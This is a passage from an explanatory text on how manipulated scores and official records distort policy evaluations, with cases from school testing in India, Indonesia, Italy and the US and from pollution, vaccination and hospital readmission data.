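Manipulation can also affect pupils' later lives. Dee and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing pupils who scored around the pass mark before and after the 2011 reforms, then subtracting the change over the same period among pupils with higher scores, whom the reforms should not have affected. Having a score manipulated above the pass mark raised a pupil's chance of graduating from high school by about 17 percentage points. Across the city, manipulation allowed about 1,000 more pupils to graduate each year.

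But manipulation also reduced by about 10 percentage points the chance that a pupil would complete the courses for an advanced diploma, though this estimate was only marginally statistically significant. Without manipulation, many pupils who failed studied the material again and retook the exam, and some went on to advanced courses that they would have skipped if they had been given a pass. A false pass could therefore keep some pupils from dropping out but leave others with a weaker grounding in mathematics.

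Diamond and Persson's *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (2016) also found that teachers in Sweden inflated scores near grade cutoffs. The study compared pupils whose scores fell in the range where teachers could inflate them with pupils just outside it. According to Dee and colleagues' summary, an inflated score led to between half a year and a year of additional education. These gains were larger for low-skilled pupils, who may also have earned more later.

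Other forms of cheating can do more harm. Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, found that pupils from middle schools where cheating had occurred were more likely to drop out of high school. Unlike a false pass on a graduation exam, a falsely high score in an earlier year may not earn the pupil a qualification, and it could hide the need for extra help.

These effects make later outcomes less useful as audit measures than they seem. A false pass can cause a pupil to graduate, so graduation is not an independent check on exam results. In the bonus example, the share of pupils with a false pass is 8 percentage points higher in the bonus schools. If each false pass raised the chance of graduating by 17 points, as in New York, the graduation rate in those schools would be about 1.4 points higher even if pupils had learned nothing more. An evaluator might take the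 extra graduates as confirmation that the bonus had improved teaching.

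## Retests, changed exam rules and incentive trials in schools

Pupils' knowledge changes little in a month. If the same pupils answer the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, and outsiders supervise and mark the second test, most of a large gap between the scores is probably error. The Chicago retest relied on similar reasoning, but Jacob and Levitt had picked most of the classrooms for looking suspicious. Later studies retested ordinary schools.

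### The same questions a month apart

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has tested pupils in grades 1 to 8 of its government schools every year since 2011. The test, called Pratibha Parv, covers about 7 million children in 110,000 schools, and teachers supervise and mark it in their own schools. In *Myths of Official Measurement*, Singh and Berg (2024) compared pupils' recorded answers in January 2017 with their answers to the same questions in February, when the researchers' staff ran the test. They compared answers from 283 schools and used only multiple-choice questions, which leave markers no room for judgement.

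| | Correct on official test | Correct on retest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.0% | 25.1% | 38.9 points |
| Hindi | 71.7% | 37.9% | 33.8 points |

Nearly all pupils attended the official test, but only about 53% were in school on the day of the researchers' unannounced retest. Those who took both tests had slightly higher official scores than the rest. The gap between official and retest scores was smaller for stronger pupils, so it would probably have been a little larger if everyone had taken the retest.

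Pupils may have tried less hard on the retest, or crammed for the official test and then forgotten what they had learned. Results from Grade 8 help separate these explanations from cheating, because in that grade the state used several versions of the test and sent the answers to another school for marking. The gap in mathematics was 54 points in Grade 7 and 31 in Grade 8, and the gap in Hindi was 36 points in Grades 6 and 7 and 9 in Grade 8. Forgetting and low effort should affect Grade 8 about as much as the grades just below it, so the smaller gaps suggest that the stricter rules prevented a lot of cheating. The remaining 31 points in mathematics could be due to cheating that the rules did not stop, or to lower effort on the retest.

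Observers also watched the official test in 51 classrooms at 17 other schools. They saw pupils copying in 50 classrooms, and in 20 the teacher left the room for part of the test. Some teachers gave hints or helped pupils correct wrong answers, even though they knew observers were present.

Cheating was so common that a pupil's recorded answer to a question was a weak predictor of their answer on the retest. In Grade 7 mathematics, pupils recorded as answering a question correctly were only about 4 percentage points more likely to get it right on the retest than pupils recorded as answering it wrongly. In Grade 8 the difference was about 13 points.

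Formal stakes do not explain this, because pupils moved up automatically until Grade 9 and teachers' pay and promotion did not depend on the results. But one teacher told the researchers that if schools reported honest grades, an official would come "with a stick" to ask why they were so low. Honest reporting took effort and could invite questions, while nobody punished inflated scores. A vague fear of criticism may be enough to cause cheating when it is easy and goes unpunished.

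A good audit measure therefore needs outside supervision, as NAEP has, as well as low stakes.

### What the inflated scores can still be used for

Official test scores in Madhya Pradesh were a poor guide to how much pupils knew and how much they were improving. Between 2012–13 and 2016–17, the average school's score rose from 57 to 69 out of 100, and the share of schools with a failing grade fell from 21% to 3%. If the state had judged its reforms by these scores, it would have credited them with nearly eliminating failing grades. Independent surveys found much less improvement. The share of Grade 3 pupils in government schools who could read a Grade 2 text rose from 7% in 2012 to 10% in 2016.

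The official test added more points to weak pupils' scores than to strong pupils' scores. In Hindi, official scores exceeded retest scores by just over 40 points for pupils in the bottom tenth of the previous year's scores, and by under 15 for those in the top tenth. An equal addition for every pupil would cancel out when an evaluator compared treated and control schools, but an unequal one can hide part of a programme's effect. Suppose a reading programme raises a weak pupil's true score from 20% to 60%, and the official test adds 40 points to the lower score and 15 to the higher one. The official score then rises from 60% to 75%, so an evaluation would record only 15 points of a 40-point gain, even if teachers cheated in exactly the same way with and without the programme.

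School rankings preserved more information. A school that ranked ten percentiles higher in the retest ranked on average 4.5 percentiles higher in the official mathematics results and 5.7 higher in Hindi. For many purposes this agreement is only moderate, although Singh and Berg call the two rankings strongly correlated. Suppose the state sends extra help to the fifth of schools with the lowest official scores. If school averages follow bell curves, the help would reach about 42% of the truly weakest fifth in mathematics and 49% in Hindi, compared with 20% if the state picked schools at random. The official ranking may be somewhat better than these figures imply, because the retest covered only about 25 pupils per school, which made its own ranking noisy.

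Schools also kept similar places in the official ranking from year to year. This is weaker evidence that the ranking is accurate, since a school that cheats every year can keep its place.

In principle, a state could pay teachers according to their pupils' ranks, and the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal have designed a bonus that needs no other information. Singh and Berg doubt that the rankings in Madhya Pradesh would remain reliable if teachers' pay depended on them. Officials there paid attention to schools' grades rather than their ranks, so teachers had no particular reason to distort the order, but a bonus for rank would give them a reason to do so.

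### A lottery for the test itself

Most trials assign a programme by lottery and give everyone the same test. A lottery can instead decide how each school gives the test. The method of testing can't change what pupils learned before the test, so its true effect on learning is zero, and any difference in average scores beyond chance is a difference in measurement error.

The government of Andhra Pradesh, in south-eastern India, ran a trial of this kind in February 2019. It wanted to send parents report cards comparing local schools and needed scores they could trust. Singh (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Myths of Official Measurement*, reports the results for Grade 4 pupils in 2,462 schools in one district. A lottery among 284 clusters of neighbouring schools assigned 1,694 schools to test on tablets and 768 to test on paper.

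Both groups answered the same multiple-choice questions. In the paper schools, teachers supervised their own pupils, but each booklet came in three versions and was marked elsewhere. Roughly the same rules had reduced cheating in Grade 8 in Madhya Pradesh. In the tablet schools, a local education official brought the tablets and collected them afterwards. Pupils saw one question at a time, which made copying harder, and teachers couldn't change answers after the test.

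Pupils might have scored lower on tablets simply because they had never used one. To check this, research staff retested pupils on paper in 117 of the schools within two weeks.

| Difference in percentage points correct | Mathematics | Telugu (state language) | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper schools: official score minus retest | +17 | +12 | +15 |
| Tablet schools: official score minus retest | −3 | −4 | −2 |
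| Difference between the two rows | 20 | 16 | 17 |
| Paper minus tablet, official scores in all schools | 28 | 21 | 26 |

The small shortfalls in the tablet schools were not statistically significant, though unfamiliarity with tablets may have lowered scores slightly. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore came from inflated scores on the paper tests.

The retest probably underestimates the inflation, because the method of official testing also affected retest scores. Pupils who had taken the first test on paper did somewhat better on the retest than pupils who had used tablets, even though the lottery should have made the groups similar. Singh suggests that teachers in the paper schools may have used spare booklets for revision, or that pupils found it easier to answer the same questions in the same format.

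Singh registered the trial publicly in June 2020, over a year after the tests (Singh 2020, *Using tablet-based testing to reduce cheating in large-scale student assessments*). The registration therefore can't show that Singh chose the outcomes and comparisons in advance. But a difference of 16 to 20 points in every subject is unlikely to result from selective reporting.

The inflation also distorted comparisons between types of school. In mathematics, private schools scored 3.1 points higher than government schools on paper but 5.6 points lower on tablets. The gap in Telugu reversed in the same way, and in English the private schools' lead fell from 6.2 to 3.0 points. An analyst who used the paper scores could therefore mistake the effect of more cheating for better teaching. Neither set of scores isolates the effect of private schooling, because the families who choose private schools differ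 from those who do not.

### Checking the cheating detectors

Singh used the retest in Andhra Pradesh to check a statistical algorithm for detecting cheating that researchers had developed for Italian schools. The algorithm looks for classrooms with high average scores, little variation between pupils, few blank answers and many identical answers. It flagged 38–43% of classrooms tested on paper but only 2–5% of those tested on tablets. Official scores were 17 to 21 points above retest scores in the flagged schools, but differed little on average in the others. The same pattern appeared among schools tested on paper, so the algorithm was not merely detecting who had used a tablet.

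This is encouraging because cheating was far more common here than in Chicago, and detectors that compare classrooms with one another could fail if most of them cheat. But Singh ran the algorithm on paper and tablet schools together, and about two-thirds of the schools had used tablets, so it had a large group of mostly honest classrooms for comparison. It might do less well in a state where every school tests on paper.

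The trial can't separate the effect of the tablets from the effect of the official who brought them. The trial also covered only one round of testing, so teachers had little time to find ways around the new system. Singh mentions earlier reforms in India that used technology to reduce absence among health workers. Those reforms failed soon after they began, with the tacit agreement of senior officials.

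### Indonesia's computer exams

Indonesia changed its testing nationwide. Its Grade 9 exam largely determines which senior secondary school a pupil can enter, and local governments treat good results as a matter of prestige. Pupils bought leaked answers or got them from teachers, and some teachers corrected answer sheets before sending them for marking. In 2015 the education ministry's "integrity index", based on suspicious answer patterns, indicated cheating in a third of junior secondary schools. Giving pupils in the same room different booklets had not stopped the cheating, even after the number of versions rose from two to twenty.

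The ministry then introduced a computer exam that drew questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject. Each pupil got a different set, and the system marked the answers automatically. The exam began in 40 junior secondary schools in 2015, and by 2019 it had reached 78% of all junior secondary schools.

*Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) compared score changes in schools that switched from paper exams with those in schools still using paper in 2019. Switching lowered a school's average score by 6.3 points out of 100 in the first year, about half a standard deviation. Schools applied to switch rather than being randomly assigned, but scores in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

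Pupils' inexperience with computers could have caused some of the fall, so Berkhout and colleagues split schools by their earlier integrity index and by whether they had a computer lab. They used the results to predict what would happen if one of these differences disappeared.

| Schools in the prediction | Predicted fall in score |
|---|---|
| As they were | 6.6 points |
| As if all had computer labs | 5.8 points |
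| As if all had a high integrity index | 3.4 points |

By this calculation, the difference in cheating accounts for 3.2 points of the fall and the lack of computer labs for 0.8. The calculation does not explain the 3.4 points that schools would still lose if all had a high index. The index may have missed some cheating in schools where it was high, or the new exam may have been harder in ways that having a computer lab did not offset.

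Computer exams also revealed a larger score gap between rich and poor districts. When schools used paper, average scores in the richest fifth of districts (by household spending) were only 0.5 points higher than in the poorest fifth. In the schools' first year on computers, the gap was 6.2 points. A government that used the paper results to decide where to send money would have seen little reason to favour poor districts.

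Rankings changed too. The table shows how strongly rankings in 2015, when these schools used paper, correlated with rankings in 2011 and 2019. It covers the 226 districts where every school had switched from paper by 2019.

| Ranking | 2015 with 2011 (both on paper) | 2015 with 2019 (on computers) |
|---|---|---|
| All schools | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Schools within the same district | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Districts | 0.53 | −0.10 |

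District rankings on the paper exams had been fairly stable for years, but they had almost no relationship to the rankings on the computer exams. Cheating was concentrated in particular regions, so it changed the order of districts more than the order of schools within each district. Paper scores could therefore help a family choose between two nearby schools, but were a very bad guide to which districts needed help. The stability of rankings, such as those in Madhya Pradesh, does not establish that they are accurate.

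### Did learning improve after the cheating stopped?

If pupils can't cheat, they and their teachers have more reason to work. *From Cheating to Learning* (Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Indonesian study, found that scores recovered within two years of the switch and suggested that pupils were learning more. For schools that already had computer labs, RISE Indonesia's *How Computers Helped Indonesia Move From a Cheating Culture* (2020) reports an effect of −8.9 points in the first year after switching and −3.9 points in the third.

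The researchers' 2024 article no longer supports that conclusion. The effect is estimated by comparison with schools still using paper, and cheating was falling there too. As more schools in a district switched to computers, fewer people needed leaked answers, so the answers became harder to get. Teachers from schools that had switched may also have supervised exams elsewhere more strictly. Suppose computers permanently lower a school's score by 9 points, and reduced cheating then lowers scores in the paper schools by 5. The estimated loss shrinks from 9 points to 4, although no student has learned more.

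When Berkhout and colleagues adjusted for falling cheating in the paper schools, the recovery disappeared. This does not prove that there was no learning, because the corrected and uncorrected estimates were not significantly different. Across all paper schools, the fall in scores associated with neighbours' switching was small and not significant, and it was large only in schools where the index had indicated cheating. The study could follow schools for at most three years, because the government abolished the exam in 2020.

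Even a clear recovery would have been hard to interpret, since new ways of cheating would also raise scores. Berkhout and colleagues knew of few reported cases of cheating in the computer exams they studied. The Jakarta Post's *State university entrance exam organizers vow to stamp out mass cheating* (2025) later reported organised cheating in Indonesia's computer-based university entrance exam, including candidates who had hired other people to sit it for them. Giving each candidate a unique set of questions makes leaked answers useless, but it does not prevent impersonation.

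### Small classes in southern Italy

In India and Indonesia, teachers and pupils had some reason to want higher scores. In Italy, error responded to a treatment that had nothing to do with rewards. Angrist, Battistin and Vuri (2016), in *In a Small Moment*, wanted to know whether primary pupils learn more in smaller classes. A simple comparison of small and large classes could mislead, because schools with small classes differ in other ways. They therefore used a rule that usually limited classes to 25 pupils (later 27). If r is the number of pupils in a year group and c is the limit, then

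predicted class size = r / (the whole-number part of (r − 1)/c, plus 1).

With a limit of 25 pupils per class, a year group of 25 makes one class, but a year group of 26 makes two classes of 13. Schools had some flexibility, so actual class sizes changed less sharply. The rule still caused differences in class size between schools with nearly the same number of pupils.

In southern Italy, reducing class size by ten pupils raised scores by about 0.10 standard deviations, two to three times the effect in the rest of the country. But the researchers' algorithm also flagged about 14% of southern classes for suspicious answers, and the same reduction in class size increased that share by 4 to 6 percentage points.

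The test had no consequences for pupils, who never learned their scores, and did not affect teachers' pay. But teachers had to copy each pupil's answers onto a machine-readable sheet after school without extra pay. Angrist and colleagues think that some teachers avoided this work by inventing answers. In classes with manipulated scores, nearly all recorded answers were correct, on easy and hard questions alike. A teacher who wanted only to raise the average without attracting suspicion would have changed only some of the answers to hard questions. Teachers of large classes were more likely to share the copying with colleagues, who might notice if someone made up answers.

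External monitors made it possible to separate learning from manipulation. The testing agency sent them to a random fifth of the country's school institutions, where they supervised the test and copied out some of the answers themselves. They were mostly retired teachers and heads who had not recently worked in the same town. Because assignment was random, pupils in monitored and unmonitored institutions should have had the same knowledge on average. In the south, monitors reduced the share of suspicious classes by about 6 percentage points and lowered mathematics scores by 0.18 standard deviations.

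Let β be the effect of a ten-pupil reduction on learning, and γ the effect of manipulation on a class's score. If monitors affect scores only by preventing manipulation, then

effect of monitors on scores = γ × effect of monitors on manipulation

effect of smaller classes on scores = β + γ × effect of smaller classes on manipulation.

With rounded figures for the south, the first equation is −0.18 = γ × (−0.06), so γ is 3 standard deviations. With the lower estimate of 4 points for manipulation, the second equation is 0.10 = β + 3 × 0.04, so β is −0.02. Manipulation can therefore account for the entire apparent benefit of small classes. Angrist and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they estimated both effects together.

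An increase of 3 standard deviations is implausibly large, probably because the algorithm misclassified some classes. If it detects only half of the manipulation that monitors prevent, the measured fall in manipulation is half the true fall, and γ comes out twice as large as it should. But the algorithm would also detect only half of the extra manipulation in small classes, so the two errors cancel when γ is multiplied by that extra manipulation, and β is unaffected. This holds only if the algorithm's error rates do not change with class size or monitoring.

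The calculation also assumes that manipulation raises scores as much in the classes affected by monitors as in those affected by class size. The apparent benefit of small classes was much larger in institutions without monitors than in those with them, a simpler comparison that supports the same conclusion without that assumption.

### Monitors as a remedy

Random monitoring can help an evaluation even if most schools have no monitor. In the hypothetical bonus scheme, the authority could send monitors to a random fifth of the bonus schools and a random fifth of the control schools. If monitors keep the false-positive rate at 5% in both groups, the recorded effect is 4.75 points among monitored schools, close to the true effect of 5, and still 13 among the others. Schools should learn about the visit as late as possible, because teachers who expect honest marking may teach differently. Monitors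 would not remove error due to coaching.

Monitoring also depends on monitors showing up and doing their job. Madhya Pradesh officially assigned an outside monitor to every school, but the monitors rarely visited the classrooms that researchers observed. At schools they did visit, they usually spoke briefly with staff and looked at the paperwork. Singh suggests using independently supervised samples to measure average learning, and reserving technology such as tablets for purposes that need a reliable score from every school.

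### Paying for scores in Kenya, Mexico and India

Unlike these studies, incentive trials randomly change the rewards for high scores. An evaluator can combine such a trial with a second exam or a check for copying.

In *Teacher Incentives* (2010), Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied 100 rural primary schools in Kenya. For two years, a charity offered teachers in half of them prizes that depended on their school's results in the government's district exams. The prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. Pupils in the prize schools did better on the exams that determined the prizes, but not on a separate exam that the charity gave in both groups. Those gains did not last after the scheme ended.

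Teachers' behaviour is consistent with much of the gain coming from coaching. They did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. In the model of divided effort, teachers shift towards preparing pupils for one exam when doing so raises the rewarded score faster than teaching does. The fading of the gains is weaker evidence, since pupils also forget things they have truly learned. The lack of gains on the charity's exam is more informative, though it could partly reflect differences in what the two exams covered.

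The Kenyan scheme also changed who took the exam. To stop teachers from leaving out weak pupils, it gave absent pupils a low score in the prize formula. As a result, more pupils in the prize schools took the exam, although no fewer dropped out of school. An evaluator who compared only pupils with exam results would therefore have compared different kinds of pupils. This problem of missing outcomes is in addition to any error in the scores.

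A Mexican trial called ALI paid for results on mathematics tests in 88 high schools. In some schools only pupils could earn money, in others only teachers could, and in a third group pupils, teachers and administrators all could. Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2015), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, found the largest gains when everyone could earn money, smaller gains when only pupils could, and no effect when only teachers could.

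Pupils paid for their scores have a reason to copy. In *Cheating and Incentives*, Martinelli, Parker and colleagues (2018) looked statistically for pupils whose answers matched too closely, and found more copying where pupils could earn money. Copying increased over time, as if pupils were learning how to do it. According to Berkhout and colleagues' summary, the share of suspicious exams rose from 7% to 32% after two years of payments.

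Behrman and colleagues adjusted their estimates for copying and still found that payments to pupils raised scores. The size of the adjustment matters because extra copying can raise the average score without any learning. For example, if copying adds half a standard deviation to a pupil's score and payments lead an extra 25% of pupils to copy, the average rises by 0.125 standard deviations. The adjustment will be too small if many copiers escape detection, and too large if honest pupils are counted as copiers because they studied together and gave the same wrong answers.

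Results from India were more favourable to incentives. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied bonuses for teachers in rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh, based on their pupils' gains in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the control schools. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which did not count towards the bonus.

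Science and social studies served as a kind of audit measure because they were not rewarded. Tricks for a mathematics test should not help pupils with questions about plants, and science scores would have fallen if teachers had taken time from science to prepare for the rewarded tests. The gains in science and social studies suggest that the subjects supported each other, perhaps because pupils who read better can learn more from a science textbook. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, work on one task made the other easier. Pupils also improved on questions that tested understanding, not only on those that resembled textbook exercises. Neither result rules out some inflation in mathematics and language scores.

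### Why the trials disagree

Neither the Kenyan nor the Indian scheme reduced teachers' absence, and in both, teachers spent extra time preparing pupils for tests. The benefits carried over to other subjects only in India. The design of the tests may help explain this, because preparing pupils for many unfamiliar questions about concepts, as in India, is more like ordinary teaching than preparing them for a predictable exam. The bonus rules also differed. In India teachers earned more for each additional point of average improvement, while in Kenya prizes went to the schools with the best or most improved results, so a school with little hope of winning had less reason to try. The trials differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

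In Mexico, paying pupils increased both measured learning and copying, while paying only teachers did not raise scores. Pupils do their own studying and fill in their own answers, so a payment to them can lead them both to study harder and to copy without a teacher's help. This may explain the difference.

If a government adopted one of these schemes, its effect would depend partly on who ran the test. Singh points out that in prominent trials of performance pay in India, East Africa and China, researchers or their partner organisations collected the test scores that determined the payments. Those trials estimate the effect of a bonus combined with fairly honest testing. In Andhra Pradesh, the government's own paper tests exaggerated scores by 12 to 17 points, even with several booklet versions, central marking and no bonus. A teacher paid according to such a test could earn more by supervising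 it less carefully, without any extra teaching.

Singh therefore argues that estimates of a bonus scheme's cost-effectiveness should include the cost of a test that teachers can't easily manipulate. He estimates that the tablets would cost about half a dollar per pupil tested if a district used them for several weeks a year. Some of this would replace money schools already spend on printing and marking. In Indonesia, computer exams cut the annual cost of running the national exam from $9.2 million to $2.4 million, not counting the large initial investment in computers and servers.

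## Official records of pollution, vaccination, hospital care and crime

Teachers in Madhya Pradesh ran and marked the tests that officials used to judge their schools. Many other public statistics come from people with a similar interest in the result. Researchers can check such a record when there is an independent measure of the same thing, such as satellite data or a household survey.

### Air pollution in Chinese cities

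China's central government judges city leaders partly on air quality. For years, each city's environmental bureau collected readings from its pollution monitors and sent them to the central authority, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitors to a system that sent it the readings in real time, with deadlines of 1 January 2013 for some cities and 1 January 2014 for others. The instruments for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

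In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) studied this switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. They used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the days before the switch and another to the days after, and measures the jump between them. Changing how readings reach the government can't change the air overnight, so any jump is a change in error, as with the tablets in Andhra Pradesh, provided that nothing else changed on the same day. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of its average level after the switch.

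Many cities made the switch on 1 January, in the most polluted season, so the air itself could have got worse. Satellite data make this unlikely. Satellites measure how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the air, and local officials can't alter the result. After adjustment for season and weather, this measure fell by 0.005 at the switch, compared with an average of about 0.56. The 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of more than about 7%.

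The same switch applied to nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide readings. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. The central government judged cities on an index that PM10 determined more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from under-reporting the other two pollutants. A purely technical change in reporting would probably have affected all three.

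The size of the jump varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with continuous data, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in those where the air was actually dirtier. As a result, the official figures understated the difference between clean and dirty cities.

The exact size of the error is somewhat uncertain. In 49 cities, stations reported no PM10 data for more than two months before the switch, so readings from just before it are missing. The new system also required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, although Greenstone and colleagues found that this rule could not produce the jump by itself.

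The switch to automatic monitoring also distorts evaluations of the government's "war on pollution", of which it was a central part. In the study's data, the satellite measure of pollution fell by 18% between 2012 and 2016, while average reported PM10 rose from 85 to 88. The reported figures alone would suggest that the campaign achieved nothing, because more accurate reporting hid the improvement in air quality.

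### Tighter limits on power plants

The jump at automation reveals an error that already existed, but it does not show that a particular policy caused it. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, come closer to showing this. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants, and set much tougher limits in "key regions", which were heavily polluted and populous. Plants measured the gas in their own chimneys with automatic monitors. Karplus and colleagues compared these readings with satellite measurements around 35 relatively isolated plants. Converted from logarithms to percentages, their estimates are:

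| | Change in limit (mg per cubic metre) | Change on plants' monitors | Change on satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 400 to 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 400 to 50 | −40% | no significant change |

Satellites also pick up gas from neighbouring sources, so the satellite measure can fall less than the reported one even when the reports are accurate. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the most isolated plants, the two measures fell by almost the same amount outside the key regions. In the key regions, the satellite measure should have fallen by about 28% if the two had moved in the same proportion as elsewhere, but its 95% interval excludes any fall larger than about 17%.

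This is good evidence that the tougher limit affected the error, but it comes from few plants. The recorded fall in the key regions is also imprecise, with an interval from 4% to 62%. Plants could have produced the gap without falsifying readings, by shifting production to dirtier units without monitors. Every reading would then be accurate, but the plant's total emissions would not have fallen as much as its readings suggested. Many plants in the key regions also reported that they were breaking the new limit, so it is unlikely that all plants falsified their readings.

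### Who runs the monitors after automation

Automatic reporting did not end manipulation in the cities. Officials could still spray water near a sensor, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore took control of the stations from city governments and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself so they would not depend on the cities for money.

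*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then started giving other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. Among pairs of cities and firms that ever signed a contract, the reform raised the chance of signing one in a given quarter by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. The increase was concentrated in cities whose leader was still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5%, but satellite measurements did not change significantly.

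Cities chose when to sign these contracts, and satellites measure fine particles much less precisely than ground stations do, so a small real improvement could have gone unnoticed. But after the contract, officials also penalised fewer polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to firms farther away. One would expect the opposite if cities had cleaned the air near their monitors.

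Some cities selectively cleaned the air near pollution monitors. A bulletin from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) reports that pollution fell more near automatic monitors than in unmonitored areas, especially in cities that had manipulated their data before. The readings are correct for the air around the monitors but overstate the improvement in the city as a whole.

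The problem also occurs outside China. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors where readings appeared to have been skipped strategically. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

### Vaccination when donors paid for coverage

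In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered eligible African governments a fixed payment for each additional child immunised with DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Official coverage is the number of doses that clinics report divided by the estimated number of eligible children. Household surveys measure coverage separately by visiting a sample of families.

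Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official figures with surveys in several African countries and concluded that the official figures systematically exaggerated progress. Inflation shows up as official vaccination coverage rising faster than survey coverage once payments begin, just as inflated test scores show up as larger gains on an accountability test than on NAEP. Sandefur and Glassman interpret the vaccination results as governments misreporting to donors.

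They found a second pattern in primary education, where the false figures seem to have originated at a lower level of administration. Several countries abolished school fees and instead gave schools a grant for each pupil. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, official enrolment exceeded survey estimates by only 2.4 percentage points before the change, and the gap then grew by roughly 10 points. An evaluator who used official enrolment to judge the abolition of fees would have credited it with about 10 points of extra enrolment that the surveys did not find.

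How false figures can be detected depends on where they start. If a ministry inflates its totals, an auditor can catch it by adding up the reports from clinics or schools. If the clinics or schools inflate their own reports, the ministry's totals will match them and the ministry will be misled too. Only a count from outside the system, such as a survey, can then reveal the error.

Surveys have errors too. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared 11 survey measures across 14 low- and middle-income countries and found that people typically reported much more vaccination than administrative records showed. This exaggeration may grow if a vaccination drive makes parents more reluctant to admit that a child missed a dose. Survey coverage would then rise too, and comparing it with official figures would understate how inflated those figures are.

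The timing of payments is also weaker evidence than a lottery, because governments applied for the payments. A reader's comment published by the Center for Global Development raised a related objection to an analysis of almost 200 surveys by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. It said the analysis tried to explain the gap between official and survey coverage only by whether a country had a GAVI agreement, although the surveys must have differed in many other ways. Comparing DTP3 with a vaccine that earned no payment can help answer such objections, because a bad estimate of the number of children would distort the coverage figures for both vaccines, while the payment gave governments a reason to inflate only DTP3.

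### Hospital readmissions and a longer claim form

According to Ody and Cutler's *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2019), about a fifth of hospital admissions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, lead to another admission within 30 days. A law of March 2010 created penalties for hospitals with higher readmission rates than expected after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The penalties began in October 2012, and most of the measured improvement came in the 30 months between those dates. According to Harvard Medical School's *Fewer Hospital Readmissions?*, most observers credited the penalty programme for the improvement.

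Hospitals with sicker patients will have more readmissions however good their care, so the programme adjusts for risk. A statistical model uses each patient's age, sex and diagnoses from the previous year to predict the chance of readmission. In the version that researchers use to follow changes over time,

adjusted rate = long-run average rate × (actual rate this month / average predicted risk this month).

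Suppose the long-run average, actual rate and predicted risk are all 20%. If doctors start listing more diagnoses for the same patients, predicted risk might rise to 21%. The adjusted rate then falls to 19%, even though just as many patients return to hospital.

*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, by Ody, Msall and colleagues, shows that hospitals recorded more diagnoses per admission after a change in the claim form. Until the end of 2010, the electronic form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. From January 2011, Medicare encouraged hospitals to use a new version with room for 25. The share of admissions with nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% had eleven or more.

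Ody and colleagues recalculated every patient's risk from only the first nine diagnoses on each claim to undo the effect of the new form. This is a reasonable substitute for the old form because hospitals listed the diagnoses that most increased predicted risk near the top both before and after the change.

| Yearly change in adjusted readmission rate (percentage points) | All diagnoses | First nine only |
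|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014 | −0.44 | −0.56 |

The yearly fall accelerated by 1.04 points after the law passed when all diagnoses were included, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, when only the first nine were. The form therefore accounted for about half of the apparent improvement.

The other half amounts to 1.35 points over the 30 months, and the penalty may not have caused it either. Readmissions also fell for other conditions and at small rural hospitals that were exempt from the programme. Earlier studies had found larger falls where the penalty applied, but readmission rates there were higher to begin with. If one rate falls from 20% to 18% and another from 10% to 9%, both have fallen by a tenth, but the first has fallen by one percentage point more. When Ody and colleagues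 compared percentage changes, they found no significant difference between the targeted patients and either comparison group.

They conclude that the penalty either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the system by about half as much as people had thought. The second possibility would mean that hospitals also improved care for patients whose readmissions carried no penalty. That is plausible at a hospital that faced penalties for other patients, but less plausible at exempt hospitals. A later study reported by Healthcare Finance News found that readmissions fell more at exempt hospitals than at those under the programme, and attributed the decline to wider trends in medical care.

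### Error that only coincides with a treatment

The government published the final rule for the new claim form in 2009, a year before the law that created the penalty. The form would have changed without the penalty, so the resulting error coincided with the treatment but did not respond to it.

To separate the two kinds of error, let e(t, a) be the mean error at time t, where t is 0 before the treatment starts and 1 afterwards, and a is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. A before-and-after comparison includes the whole change in error:

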